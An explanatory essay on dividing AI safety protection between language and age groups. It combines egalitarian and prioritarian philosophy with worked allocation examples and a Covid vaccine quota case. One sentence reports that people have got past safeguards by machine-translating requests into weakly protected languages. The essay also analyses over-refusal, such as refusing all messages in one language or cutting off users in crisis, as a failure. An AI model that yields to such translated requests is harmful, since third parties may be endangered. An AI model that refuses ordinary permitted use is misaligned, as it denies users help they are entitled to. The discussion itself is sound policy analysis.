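# Should AI safeguards protect everyone equally, or vulnerable groups more?

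## What equal and proportional protection mean

The protections that companies build into AI systems work better for some people than for others. Developers therefore have to decide how to divide protection among language communities, cultures and age groups. They could aim to protect everyone equally, or do more for the people who stand to suffer more.

Suppose two people ask ChatGPT what crisis resources exist for suicidal thoughts, one in English and the other in Twi, a language of Ghana with little digital text for training or testing an AI system. For *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked three free AI products that question and two others about mental health, in seven languages, in June and July 2026. ChatGPT's English answers cited 17.5 sources on average and its Twi answers 4.3, and a third of the Twi answers cited none. Japanese has plenty of digital text,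 but 23% of ChatGPT's Japanese answers also cited no sources, and Perplexity, a rival product, cited roughly the same number in every language. The study counted citations and did not judge whether the answers were safe, so its figures show that ChatGPT gave Twi speakers fewer sources to follow, but not how much more danger they were in.

### Where developers divide protection

A safeguard is anything a developer adds to an AI system to prevent harm, and it usually has several parts. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described its safeguard for conversations about suicide. The company trains the model by rewarding appropriate replies and gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. A classifier (a small second model) scans conversations for signs of suicidal thinking, and when it flags one, a banner appears with helplines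 from a network that covers more than 170 countries. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, sort measures like these into a model layer, a product layer and a policy layer (the company's rules and the reviewers who apply them). All three layers involve choices about who gets how much protection.

A low-resource language has little digital text to train and test AI systems on, however many people speak it. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat writing for the think tank CEPA, gives Swahili and Burmese as examples and argues that competition between companies steers investment towards a few dominant languages.

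The developer then picks the languages to test in. In its September 2026 report on the model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists seven: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It pools all seven in its results on suicide and self-harm, so a weakness in Hindi could go unnoticed. In *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, written for the UN Development Programme and the Korea AI Safety Institute, Song, Cho and colleagues (2026) report that nobody can yet test most low-resource languages systematically for safety. When testers do compare languages, they sometimes find only small gaps. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, by amounts that varied with the type of harm.

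Thresholds are a less visible way of dividing protection. A classifier typically gives each message a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system steps in. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some dangerous content had got through, usually because the classifier had scored it as milder than it was, and said it was adjusting its thresholds. If a classifier is less accurate in Burmese than in English, Burmese speakers get a weaker filter even when the threshold is the same for every language.

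Protection also depends on how a person reaches the model. In Anthropic's longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases without a system prompt and in 94% with the one Anthropic uses on its website. The tests were small and the margins of error wide (plus or minus 14 and 7 percentage points, respectively). Still, someone who uses the same model through another company's app depends on the instructions that company wrote.

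Human reviewers can judge only what they can read, so hiring them also means choosing which languages to cover. The value of a referral likewise depends on the service it leads to. By August 2025 OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to name the 988 crisis line in the United States and Samaritans in Britain, and to send everyone else to an online directory. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test in which most chatbots gave American emergency numbers by default. When the researchers told the chatbots where the user was, only just over half found the right number.

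### Four meanings of equal protection

A developer that promises equal protection could mean any of four things.

Under equal rules, the same filter, threshold and policy apply to everyone. OpenAI roughly did this at first, with one ideal model behaviour for all users, before it added protections for those it knew to be under 18. Under equal spending, every group gets the same safety effort, regardless of the results. Residual risk is the rate of harm that remains in a group after safeguards are applied. Under equal residual risk, the developer divides its effort so that this rate is the same for every group. A protection floor sets a maximum residual risk for all groups but allows risk to differ between groups below that maximum.

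An invented example shows how much these forms of protection can differ. A chatbot has equally many users in language A and language B. Without safeguards, 100 of every 100,000 conversations in each language would contain a harmful answer. The developer runs one filter with the same threshold for both languages. It catches 80 of the 100 harmful answers in language A but only 40 in language B, leaving 20 in A and 60 in B. The developer also has 40 weeks of expert time available, and each week removes one more harmful answer per 100,000 conversations in whichever language the experts work on. The floor in this example is a maximum of 35 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations in each language.

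| Division | Weeks for A | Weeks for B | Harmful answers left in A | Harmful answers left in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rules, no further work | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Equal spending | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Equal residual risk | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Floor of 35, spare weeks to A | 15 | 25 | 5 | 35 |

Equal spending fully fixes the problem in language A but leaves language B below the agreed standard. Equal residual risk meets the standard, but speakers of A get nothing from the 40 weeks. The developer could instead catch more in language B by lowering the threshold there alone, but the rules would then be unequal.

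In this example, a week of work achieves the same in both languages, so however the developer divides its 40 weeks, 40 harmful answers remain in total. In practice, costs differ. Song and colleagues put the cost of using AI in a low-resource language at up to five times that of English, so an equal budget may buy far fewer test conversations. An even result across the two languages can then mean more harm in total, and philosophers disagree about how much extra harm a fairer division is worth.

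A system can give two groups answers of equal average quality and still expose them to unequal risk. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* compared the answers of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini to questions about managing diabetes medicines during the fast. Almost the same share of answers fully followed clinical guidelines in English (76.8%) and Arabic (77.5%), but 8.0% of the English answers and 13.8% of the Arabic ones were harmful or contradicted guidelines. With 138 answers per language, this difference is only suggestive. The effect of language on the safety scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.064), and ChatGPT on its own did worse in English.

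### Vulnerability and its proxies

Proportional protection means that safety effort rises in proportion to a group's vulnerability. Vulnerability is how likely a person or group is to suffer serious harm from the same system, given their exposure, their susceptibility and their access to help. In the invented example, speakers of B face three times the risk that speakers of A do after the common filter has run, so they get 30 of the 40 weeks. This halves the number of harmful answers in each language, to 10 in A and 30 in B, so speakers of B are still three times as likely to meet one. Proportional effort therefore doesn't produce equal safety, at least when a week of work prevents the same number of harmful answers for every group.

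Exposure is how often a person encounters the hazard. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night about her state of mind is much more exposed than someone who uses one to convert recipes. Susceptibility is how much harm the same answer does to one person compared with another. A careless reply about self-harm may not affect a novelist doing research but may seriously harm a reader who has attempted suicide before.

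Lack of recourse means having little or no other help once a safeguard has failed. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) notes that Lebanon has only one suicide prevention helpline. A caller who cannot get through has no other to call. People may also have recourse that they are afraid or unable to use. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that some people avoid helplines for fear that a call will end in an involuntary psychiatric hold, and that emergency intervention is especially fraught for minorities at higher risk of police violence. It matters which of these parts causes the risk, because more careful answers help susceptible people but do not provide a missing helpline.

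Developers rarely observe any of this directly. They see a language, a country, perhaps an age, and use group membership as a proxy for vulnerability. This can overstate or understate a person's risk. A psychiatrist in Accra who writes in Twi may be far less vulnerable than an isolated American who writes in English and has survived two suicide attempts. Saltz and Leibowicz report that past behaviour predicts suicide better than any other signal, but most AI systems have no access to a user's history and no safe way to ask for it.

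Even which group counts as vulnerable can depend on the harm being measured. Men die by suicide at much higher rates than women, but women attempt it at much higher rates. Better information would not remove the problem. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A stricter safeguard for all hundred would mostly reach people who were not going to die by suicide, even though a clinician had judged them to be at high risk. Language and age are much cruder signs of risk, but a developer can act on them from the first message.

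### Two ways to fail

Safeguards can fail through under-protection, which means not acting when harm is present, or over-restriction, which means blocking, weakening or penalising harmless use. Both happen in the same languages. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that some refused harmless requests too often while others let unsafe answers through.

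A developer that measured only under-protection could reduce it to zero in Twi by refusing every message in Twi. Twi speakers would then face less residual risk from the chatbot than anyone else, but they would be unable to use it. Refusal can also do direct harm. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a system that cuts off a conversation with a person in crisis in effect abandons them.

Anthropic's figures on suicide and self-harm show, on a small scale, the trade-off between preventing unsafe replies and avoiding needless refusals. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply to 99.30% of single messages that posed a potential risk, and refused none of the harmless ones. On the company's website, with the system prompt in place, it gave a harmless reply to 100% of the risky messages and refused 0.45% of the harmless ones. Which setting is better depends partly on how common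 each kind of message is. If harmless messages on the subject outnumbered risky ones by a hundred to one, then for every 1,000 risky messages the stricter setting would prevent 7 unsafe replies and add 450 needless refusals. That may well be acceptable, given what an unsafe reply can lead to, but deciding requires both numbers.

Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. If the classifier is worse at telling the two apart in Burmese than in English, no threshold gives Burmese speakers both of the English error rates. The developer can choose which error Burmese speakers face more often, but has to improve the classifier to reduce both.

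### Protecting users and protecting other people

Many safeguards protect someone other than the user, such as the target of a threat or the victim of a fraud. For these safeguards, the vulnerability of the user's language group is the wrong measure, because the potential victims may not belong to that group. Someone who wants forbidden help can also switch languages. Schlaepfer's article for CEPA describes how people have got past safeguards by machine-translating their requests. A weak filter in one language can therefore endanger people who don't speak it, so developers have a reason to strengthen safeguards in neglected languages even if they have no view on fairness.

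Safeguards also differ in whether the people they burden are the people they protect. An overly strict self-harm safeguard withholds harmless answers from the same group it protects. If a fraud safeguard is too strict in Twi, Twi speakers lose harmless answers, but much of the benefit may go to other people.

OpenAI scores the two kinds of protection separately. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, adding summaries of safety-relevant context improved safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The company has also treated the two differently in deciding who else may learn of a conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI sent conversations in which users planned to hurt others to human reviewers, who could ban the account and, if the threat was imminent and serious, refer the case to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases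 to the police, citing users' privacy. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an intermediate option for adults. A user can nominate a friend or relative in advance, and the company may alert that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern.

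## Nagel's two children and the rules for dividing protection

Much of the modern debate about fair division starts from an example in Thomas Nagel's 1977 Tanner Lecture, *The Justification of Equality*. Nagel imagines having two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. He is about to change jobs and can move the family to an expensive city or a semi-rural suburb. In the city, the second child can have special treatment and schooling, but the family will live less well and the neighbourhood will be unpleasant and dangerous for the first child. In the suburb, the first child, who loves sports and nature, will thrive. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city, where treatment would only make him less miserable. The family cannot compensate the child who loses out.

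Nagel held that helping the disabled child was more urgent, although the benefit would be smaller, because that child was worse off. He did not think this urgency was always decisive. How much it has to outweigh depends on how much more the healthy child would gain than the disabled child, which he left vague. Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1995) opens with Nagel's case and assigns figures to how well each child's life would go: 20 for the healthy child and 10 for the disabled child in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. The healthy child would gain 5 from the suburb and the disabled child 1 from the city, so the city is the better choice only if a unit of benefit counts more than five times as much when it goes to the disabled child. *Equality versus Priority* (2018), by Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, uses 60 and 39 for the city and 70 and 30 for the suburb. The gains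 are then 10 and 9, so the city is better if benefits to the disabled child count just over 11% more. A parent could therefore consistently choose the suburb on Parfit's figures and the city on Otsuka and Voorhoeve's.

Nagel then imagined a third child, as healthy and happy as the first. He thought helping the disabled child was still just as urgent, because he measured urgency by comparing people in pairs. But he found it very difficult to believe that sparing a few people severe hardship must always come before sparing many more people a milder but still substantial one. Choosing between the few and the many is the main difficulty for a developer with 100 million users in one language and 5 million in another.

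Nagel thought all sides of this debate agree that people should be treated as equals and disagree only about how. A utilitarian counts everyone's interests in the same sum. A defender of rights gives everyone the same protection against interference. An egalitarian of Nagel's kind puts more urgent needs before less urgent ones, no matter whose they are.

### Equality or priority

Parfit noticed that two different beliefs could lead the parent to choose the city. One is that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others, so helping the disabled child is good partly because it narrows the gap. The other, which he called the Priority View, is that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. On the Priority View, the gap has no importance in itself. Parfit compared being worse off to being at a high altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe,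 and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. He suspected that Nagel would think it equally urgent to help the disabled child if that child had no healthy sibling, in which case Nagel's concern was with priority rather than equality.

The two beliefs have different implications when the only way to reduce inequality is to make the better off worse off. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, even though it would not help anyone who is blind. Many people find this implication absurd. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection, and the Priority View avoids it.

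Egalitarians can reply that they need not care only about equality, an answer Parfit thought their critics dismissed too quickly. A moderate egalitarian can hold that if everyone is at 100, raising half of them to 200 is an improvement overall, because the benefit outweighs the new inequality. They can still object to raising half to 200 if the other half drop to 70, even though the total goes up. In 1995 Parfit judged that the levelling-down objection had great force but was not decisive. Parfit (2012) denied that moderates escape it, since they must still accept that levelling down makes things better in one way. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept this and think it clear that some unfairness disappears when everyone is equally badly off, whatever else has gone wrong.

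Some egalitarians object only to inequality that somebody is responsible for. Parfit imagined a person about to share out resources equally when a gust of wind scatters them unevenly. On some versions of this view, nobody has a duty to gather them up again, because no one has been treated unfairly. A developer can rarely blame unequal protection on chance alone. Although it did not cause the shortage of digital text in Twi, it chose which languages to test in and decided to release the product with its gaps.

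Giving priority to the worse off also requires a view about who is worse off, and this need not be the person at greater risk. Parfit asks whether to treat a painful illness that afflicts the rich or to subsidise seaside holidays for the poor, when everyone would prefer the holiday to the treatment's modest relief. Someone who puts urgent needs first will pay for the treatment, while someone who gives priority to people whose lives go worse as a whole will pay for the holidays. Similarly, a rich teenager in a suicidal crisis is more vulnerable to a careless AI answer than a poor adult in good spirits, but may still have the better life overall. Protecting people in proportion to their vulnerability can therefore favour different users than giving priority to those whose lives are going worse.

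### Enough for everyone, the worst off, or the largest total

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, and that comparing people with one another was a mistake. A review of his book *On Inequality* describes "enough" as what people need for a life they could reasonably find satisfying. The protection floor is the nearest equivalent for safeguards, but only a loose one, because a developer's floor would be a single figure for everyone. Frankfurt's standard can vary with a person's aims and circumstances, as *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) notes in criticising his arguments for it. Frankfurt also insisted that his arguments had no political implications, so a developer can't cite him to support any particular floor.

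John Rawls gave even more priority to the worst-off in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group. In Nagel's illustration, the principle favors making a thousand poor people somewhat better off over making two thousand middle-class people considerably better off. Rawls reached the principle by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their place in society and had no basis for assigning probabilities to the possibilities. He thought they would use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

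Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, alongside guarantees of equal liberty and equal opportunity, and not for sharing out each particular good. A developer who applies maximin to a safety budget is using his reasoning for a purpose he did not intend. Parfit also doubted that anyone unconcerned with inequality could defend putting the smallest benefit to the worst-off group ahead of any benefit, however large, to everyone else.

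Utilitarians, as Nagel describes them, look only at the overall balance of good and bad, whoever gets it. This often favours the badly off anyway. A given sum of money usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a utilitarian will transfer it from rich to poor without caring about equality. But this argument depends on the badly off being easier to help, which they sometimes aren't. Parfit cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that some disabled people may gain less from each unit of resources. A consistent utilitarian would then have to give them less than other people.

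### One person's risk and two people's claims

In Nagel's case the parent knows which child is disabled, but safeguards deal with risks. Otsuka and Voorhoeve based their criticism of priority on this difference, first in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009) and then in their later chapter, which replaces Nagel's two children with one, Cathy. She is healthy now but has an even chance of developing the disability. If the family moves to the city, her well-being will be 60 if she stays healthy and 39 if she doesn't. In the suburb the figures are 70 and 30. On average the suburb is slightly better for her, at 50 against 49.5.

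A parent thinking only of Cathy would therefore choose the suburb and, however things turned out, could tell her that it had been her best bet. But if improvements count for more at lower levels, the gain from 30 to 39 should outweigh the gain from 60 to 70, as it did when the gains went to two different children. Under the Priority View, the parent should then choose the city, against Cathy's interests, even though nobody else's interests are at stake. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this overlooks a moral difference. Cathy might lose by the choice but might also gain from it, whereas the disabled child in Nagel's family gets nothing in return for what his sibling gains. They report that people in surveys generally give much more extra weight to the worst off when the gains and losses fall on different people than when they fall on one person, although one critic disputes that reading of the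 studies.

One repair is to give extra weight to people with poor prospects, but not to poor outcomes themselves. This supports choosing the suburb for Cathy. But Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that it gives the wrong answer for a parent with two children who knows that exactly one of them will become disabled but not which one. The suburb offers each child better prospects, yet it is certain to leave one child thriving and the other at 30, and they think the parent should choose the city. Parfit replied by giving weight to both prospects and outcomes, without specifying how much each should get. Otsuka and Voorhoeve find this more plausible than the other versions of priority, but it can still override Cathy's interests.

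Other defenders of priority concede part of the point. *Prioritarianism* accepts that the one-child case is different and attributes the difference to autonomy, which matters when only one person's life is at stake. *In defense of priority (and equality)* argues that priority survives the criticism but gives up some of the case against equality. The debate continues in David O'Brien's *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off* (2026), which discusses a case that Otsuka himself found, where priority gives the intuitive answer and equality seems unable to.

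Developers face both kinds of choice. A strict self-harm filter may protect a user during a single crisis but get in her way the rest of the time. The same person gains and loses, as in Cathy's case, so the developer can reasonably ask what the user would choose for herself, or let her choose. Moving safety staff from English to Burmese takes protection from one group and gives it to another. The case for giving extra weight to the worse off is strongest in this second kind of choice.

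### Six units of safety effort

An invented example shows how a developer would divide its safety effort under these principles. Group A has 100 million users and suffers 8 serious harms per million users a year. Group B has 20 million users and a rate of 32, and group C has 5 million and a rate of 64. The groups therefore suffer 800, 640 and 320 harms a year respectively, or 1,760 in all. The developer has six units of effort, and each unit halves the rate in the group it is applied to.

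To prevent as many harms as possible, the developer gives each unit to the group where it will prevent the most. In A, the first three units prevent 400, 200 and 100 harms. In B, the first two prevent 320 and 160, and in C, the first prevents 160. These are the six largest reductions available, so A gets three units, B gets two and C gets one.

Under equal residual risk, the developer spends two units on B and three on C, which brings all three groups to a rate of 8. This is the only rate they can share on this budget without making anyone less safe. The sixth unit would make the rates unequal wherever it went, so the developer leaves it unused. Under priority to the worse off, a harm prevented in B counts as two in the table, and one prevented in C counts as four. Under helping the worst off first, each unit goes to the group with the highest rate at that point, and ties go to the group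 where the unit prevents the most harm.

| Rule | Units for A, B, C | Final rates per million in A, B, C | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further effort | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 32, 64 | 1,760 |
| Fewest harms | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 8, 32 | 420 |
| Equal spending | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 8, 16 | 440 |
| Floor of 16, spare units where they prevent most harm | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 8, 16 | 440 |
| Priority weights of 1, 2 and 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 8, 16 | 440 |
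| Worst off first | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 8, 8 | 600 |
| Effort proportional to starting rate, rounded | 0, 2, 4 | 8, 8, 4 | 980 |
| Equal residual risk | 0, 2, 3 (one unused) | 8, 8, 8 | 1,000 |

People with different principles could accept the same budget, including a manager who wants to spend evenly, a sufficientarian who wants everyone at 16 or below, and a prioritarian with moderate weights. That budget leads to 20 more harms a year than the minimum but halves the rate in C.

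This agreement depends on the numbers the developer puts into the rules. A floor of 32 would give the division that minimises harm, and a floor of 8 would give the one that helps the worst off first. A floor of 4 would need eight units. The choice of weights also changes the result. If all three are 1, the developer minimises harm, and if C's weight rises from 4 to 8, the division becomes 1, 2, 3. So a developer that announces a floor, or priority for the vulnerable, commits itself to very little until it gives the number.

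The figure determines how many harms in A the developer will accept to prevent one in C. Starting from the division with the fewest harms, moving one unit from A to C causes 100 more harms in A and prevents 80 in C, a ratio of 1.25 to one. Moving a second unit causes 200 more in A and prevents 40 in C, a ratio of five to one, as in Parfit's figures for Nagel's family. Moving a third causes 400 more and prevents 20, a ratio of 20 to one. The first trade looks easy to accept and the third very hard, and people who disagree about the second will need a fair procedure to decide.

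Rawls's thought experiment gives two answers, depending on what the person choosing may assume. Someone who assumed she was equally likely to be any of the 125 million users would choose the rule that minimizes total harms, because her own risk would be 3.4 in a million, compared with 4.8 under the rule that puts the worst off first. Someone who refused to assign probabilities would look at the worst position she might occupy and choose the second rule, because the risk there would be 8 in a million, compared with 32 under the first. Nagel objected that Rawls had built the egalitarian result into the thought experiment by ruling out the assumption of equal chances.

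Weights of 1, 2 and 4 are also harder to justify than they look, because the higher risk in C isn't enough on its own. Suppose that in every group a serious harm lowers a person's life from 70 to 30 on Otsuka and Voorhoeve's scale. Someone harmed in A is then exactly as badly off as someone harmed in C, so a prioritarian who looks at outcomes has no reason to count the two differently. One who looks at prospects will find only a tiny difference, because the risk lowers a user's average prospects by 0.0026 points in C and 0.0003 points in A. A weight of 4 needs some further justification, for instance that people in C are poorer or have nowhere to turn after they are harmed.

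Strict equality wastes protection in this example. The unused unit would prevent 400 harms in A without making anyone in B or C less safe, so withholding it is levelling down. A moderate egalitarian would use it. Rawls gives conflicting answers about such gains, as Parfit points out, but Rawls's main argument favours accepting them, since people who did not know their own group would not turn down a benefit that left the others no worse off. The waste arises partly because the units are whole. If the developer could split them, it could use them all and bring every group to a rate of about 6.3. That would still leave 794 harms a year, whereas the best possible division of split units would leave 410.

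Literal proportionality produces the oddest result. The starting rates are in the ratio 1 to 4 to 8, so six units divide into 0.46, 1.85 and 3.69, which round to 0, 2 and 4. Group A, initially the least vulnerable, ends with twice the risk of group C. Rounding exaggerates the gap, but the exact shares would still leave A at 5.8 and C at 5.0, with B worst off at 8.9. This happens because each unit halves the remaining risk. A group with eight times A's rate therefore needs only three more units than A to reach the same rate, but a proportional rule gives it eight times as many. A larger budget makes the imbalance worse. With 13 units, which divide exactly into 1, 4 and 8, A would end at 4 and C at 0.25.

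### If a unit of effort does not halve the risk

Halving is a simple way to model diminishing returns, but real safety work may behave differently. Suppose instead that each unit removes 8 harms per million from one group until none are left. Or suppose that units still halve the rate in A and B but cut it by only a fifth in C, because C's language has little text to work with and few testers. The second assumption is worth trying because Song and colleagues estimate that using AI in a low-resource language can cost up to five times as much as in English.

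| Rule | Units if each removes 8 per million | Harms a year | Units if effort in C cuts only a fifth | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest harms | 1, 4, 1 | 280 | 3, 3, 0 | 500 |
| Priority weights of 1, 2 and 4 | 1, 4, 1 | 280 | 2, 2, 2 | 565 |
| Equal spending | 2, 2, 2 | 560 | 2, 2, 2 | 565 |
| Proportional to starting rate | 0, 2, 4 | 1,280 | 0, 2, 4 | 1,091 |
| Worst off first | 0, 1, 5 | 1,400 | 0, 1, 5 | 1,225 |
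| Floor of 16 | needs 8 units | – | needs 8 units | – |

Two rules still give the same division, but they are a different pair. When each unit removes a fixed amount, priority gives the same division as minimising harm, and equal spending wastes a unit on group A, which needs only one. A floor of 16 cannot be met under either assumption, so a developer that had promised it would have to find more money or break the promise.

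The odd result for proportional effort disappears. Group A stays at 8 under both assumptions, while C ends at 32 under the first and about 26 under the second, so the most vulnerable group is still the worst protected. The warning against literal proportionality therefore applies only where effort has roughly the same percentage effect in every group. Strict equality does no better than before, because if each unit removes 8 per million, six units can't bring B and C down to A's rate. The developer could equalise the three at 24 only by removing protection that A already has, which would add 1,600 harms a year without helping anyone.

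Under the second assumption, the utilitarian is in the position that Sen described and gives C no effort, because effort there achieves so little. C's rate stays at 64. The prioritarian still gives C two units, even though this results in 65 more harms in total. To choose between these rules, a developer would first have to measure what a unit of work achieves in each language, which it can't do in languages it has never tested. But if retraining the underlying model lowers the risk in all three groups at once, any of these rules may favour doing that first.

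### Who owes the protection

So far the question has been how to share a fixed budget. Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), addresses the more basic question of why one person owes protection to another at all. He argued against the common view that we owe most to those we have made commitments to, such as family, friends and clients, and that strangers get what is left, because many more people are vulnerable to our choices than we have made promises to. The blog post *The Vulnerability Principle* summarises his view as the claim that people acquire special responsibilities towards others to the extent that those others depend on their choices and actions. Another post on the same blog, *Professional Responsibilities*, applies this to doctors, lawyers and teachers, whose duties to clients often include doing good as well as avoiding harm.

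Vulnerability in Goodin's sense is different from the likelihood of suffering serious harm. A person can be in great danger from a flood without being vulnerable to an AI developer, because the developer has no power over the flood. The target of a fraud that a chatbot helped to write is vulnerable to the developer's decisions about filters, even though she has never accepted any terms of service. On Goodin's view, a free user in Accra has the same kind of claim on the developer as a paying customer in New York, and a stronger one if she has nobody else to ask.

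His argument gives a developer a reason to pay the most attention to group C, but it doesn't determine how to weigh harms in C against harms in A, because users in all three groups are vulnerable to what the developer does. A duty that grows in proportion to dependence also doesn't require dividing effort in that proportion, which left group A worst protected in the 13-unit example. The argument leaves open how to divide responsibility when several parties could have prevented a harm, such as the company that trained the model and the one that wrote the app's instructions.

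Goodin's view bears more directly on the size of the budget. If the developer owes protection to everyone who depends on its choices, it can't take the six-unit budget as given. In the original example, where each group starts with two units, spending a seventh on C would cut C's rate from 16 to 8 without taking protection from A or B. The total would fall to 400 harms a year, fewer than any division of six units could achieve.

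## Covid-19 vaccine doses reserved for disadvantaged neighbourhoods

In early 2021, governments did not have enough Covid-19 vaccine for everyone who wanted it, so sending a dose to one neighbourhood meant withholding it from another. An AI developer, by contrast, can usually find the money for more safety work. California chose to favour its most disadvantaged neighbourhoods. From March 2021 it sent 40% of its supply to the ZIP codes (postal areas) in the bottom quarter of a ranking of living conditions, and 20% to each of the other three quarters. Ronayne and Har (2021), in *California to give 40% of vaccine doses to vulnerable areas*, put the favoured group at 400 ZIP codes with about 8 million people eligible for a shot.

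The Office of Governor Newsom's *California Leads with Public Health and Vaccine Equity* (2021) gave the state's reasons. The bottom quarter had suffered 40% of cases and deaths, yet the wealthiest Californians were getting vaccinated at nearly twice the rate of the most vulnerable. Newsom defended the policy as both right in itself and the quickest way to end the pandemic. The state would loosen limits on businesses and gatherings once the bottom quarter had received 2 million doses, and again at 4 million, so people in richer areas also had a reason to support the policy.

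*The integration of health equity into policy to reduce disparities* (Kwan, Vargo and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the state health department, provides figures for a rough check of whether reserving 40% of doses was too much. The ZIP codes that received the reserved doses held 27% of the population, so their supply per resident was about 1.8 times that in the rest of the state. From February 2020 to June 2021, Covid-19 killed 210 of every 100,000 people in the bottom quarter of neighbourhoods and about 117 of every 100,000 elsewhere, which is also a ratio of 1.8. Whether or not anyone intended it, the state divided doses between the bottom quarter and everyone else almost exactly in proportion to their death rates. The other three quarters each got 20% of doses, although the death rate in the second-lowest quarter was two and a half times that in the highest.

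Proportional effort gave odd results in the six-unit example because each unit halved a group's remaining risk. A vaccine dose mainly protects one person, and on average it prevents more deaths when that person was in more danger. Someone who cares only about minimising deaths and someone who gives priority to the worse off would therefore both keep sending doses to the people at highest risk until none of them were waiting. They can still disagree about whether neighbourhood is a good way to find the people at highest risk.

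### Ranking places instead of people

Before any vaccine was available, the National Academies' *Framework for Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) had already suggested reserving some doses for vulnerable areas. Written by a committee to guide the US government, it proposed vaccinating people in phases, beginning with health workers and people at high medical risk. The federal government would divide the supply among the states by population but might hold back about 10% for areas of special need, such as the most vulnerable quarter of each state. The committee did not want vulnerable areas to get all the vaccine first within each phase, but it held that equal concern for everyone need not mean equal shares.

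The committee recommended finding those areas with the Social Vulnerability Index of the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *The Relationship Between Social Vulnerability and COVID-19 Incidence Among Louisiana Census Tracts* explains how the index is calculated. The CDC takes 15 census figures for every census tract, a small area that in California averages about 5,000 people. It ranks the tracts on each figure and groups the figures into four themes: economic position, household make-up (including disability), minority status and language, and housing and transport. It adds up the ranks within each theme to get a theme score, then uses the sum of the theme scores to give the tract an overall place between 0 and 1.

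California used its own Healthy Places Index, which combines 25 characteristics of a tract, from income and schooling to tree cover and drinking water. Its makers used a regression to give more weight to characteristics that help to predict life expectancy at birth. According to *California mortality and the Healthy Places Index*, the state health department found that Covid-19 mortality in 2020 rose steadily as the index fell, even after allowing for age, sex, race and occupation. The evidence for the CDC's index is more mixed. *Exploring the role of the social vulnerability index* found that the total score predicted counties' vaccination rates poorly, although some of the themes may do better. It did not test how well the index identifies people in danger.

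Covid-19 killed Black, Latino and Native American people at much higher rates than white people, so officials could have considered race directly. The National Academies committee gave three reasons not to rely on race alone. Communities that doctors had mistreated in the past might suspect that a new vaccine was being tested on them, race does not account for other causes of ill health, and someone might challenge the policy in court. California could not base such a policy on race because of Proposition 209, a state ballot measure. The state also lacked the data. Kwan and colleagues found that at any given time between 50% and 75% of case records could not be classified by race, while only a small proportion could not be matched to a score on the index.

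Place and race still overlapped. The CDC's index includes minority status, which is why California could not use it. In California, people from minority groups make up the largest share of residents in the tracts with the lowest scores. An index of places can therefore direct vaccine towards groups that the law does not let officials name. *Disadvantage Indices Deployed to Promote Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Srivastava, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) counted 37 states that had used an index of this kind to plan vaccination by the end of March 2021.

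### How much a quota adds

The effect of reserving doses for a group depends on the order in which the doses go out, so a figure such as 10% or 40% often doesn't measure how much extra help the group gets.

Suppose a clinic has ten doses and a queue ranked by medical priority. Disadvantaged people hold places 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and the clinic reserves four doses for them. Without a reserve, the doses would go to the first ten people, four of whom are disadvantaged. If the clinic hands out the reserved doses first, they go to places 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the six open doses go to the other people in the first ten. The same ten people get vaccinated as without a reserve. If the clinic hands out the open doses first, they go to places 1 to 6, two of whom are disadvantaged. The reserved doses then go to places 7, 10, 13 and 16, so six disadvantaged people get a dose and the people in places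 8 and 9 go without.

| Reserve | Places that get a dose | Disadvantaged people vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10 | 4 |
| Four doses, handed out first | 1 to 10 | 4 |
| Four doses, handed out last | 1 to 7, 10, 13, 16 | 6 |
| Six doses, handed out first | 1 to 7, 10, 13, 16 | 6 |

The last two rows are the same policy in practice, although one clinic would announce a 40% quota and the other a 60% quota. Economists call a reserve that goes out first a "minimum guarantee", because it changes who gets doses only if the group would otherwise have fallen short of the quota. They call a reserve that goes out last "over and above". *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (2021) traces the distinction to a 1984 study of jobs reserved for disadvantaged groups in India.

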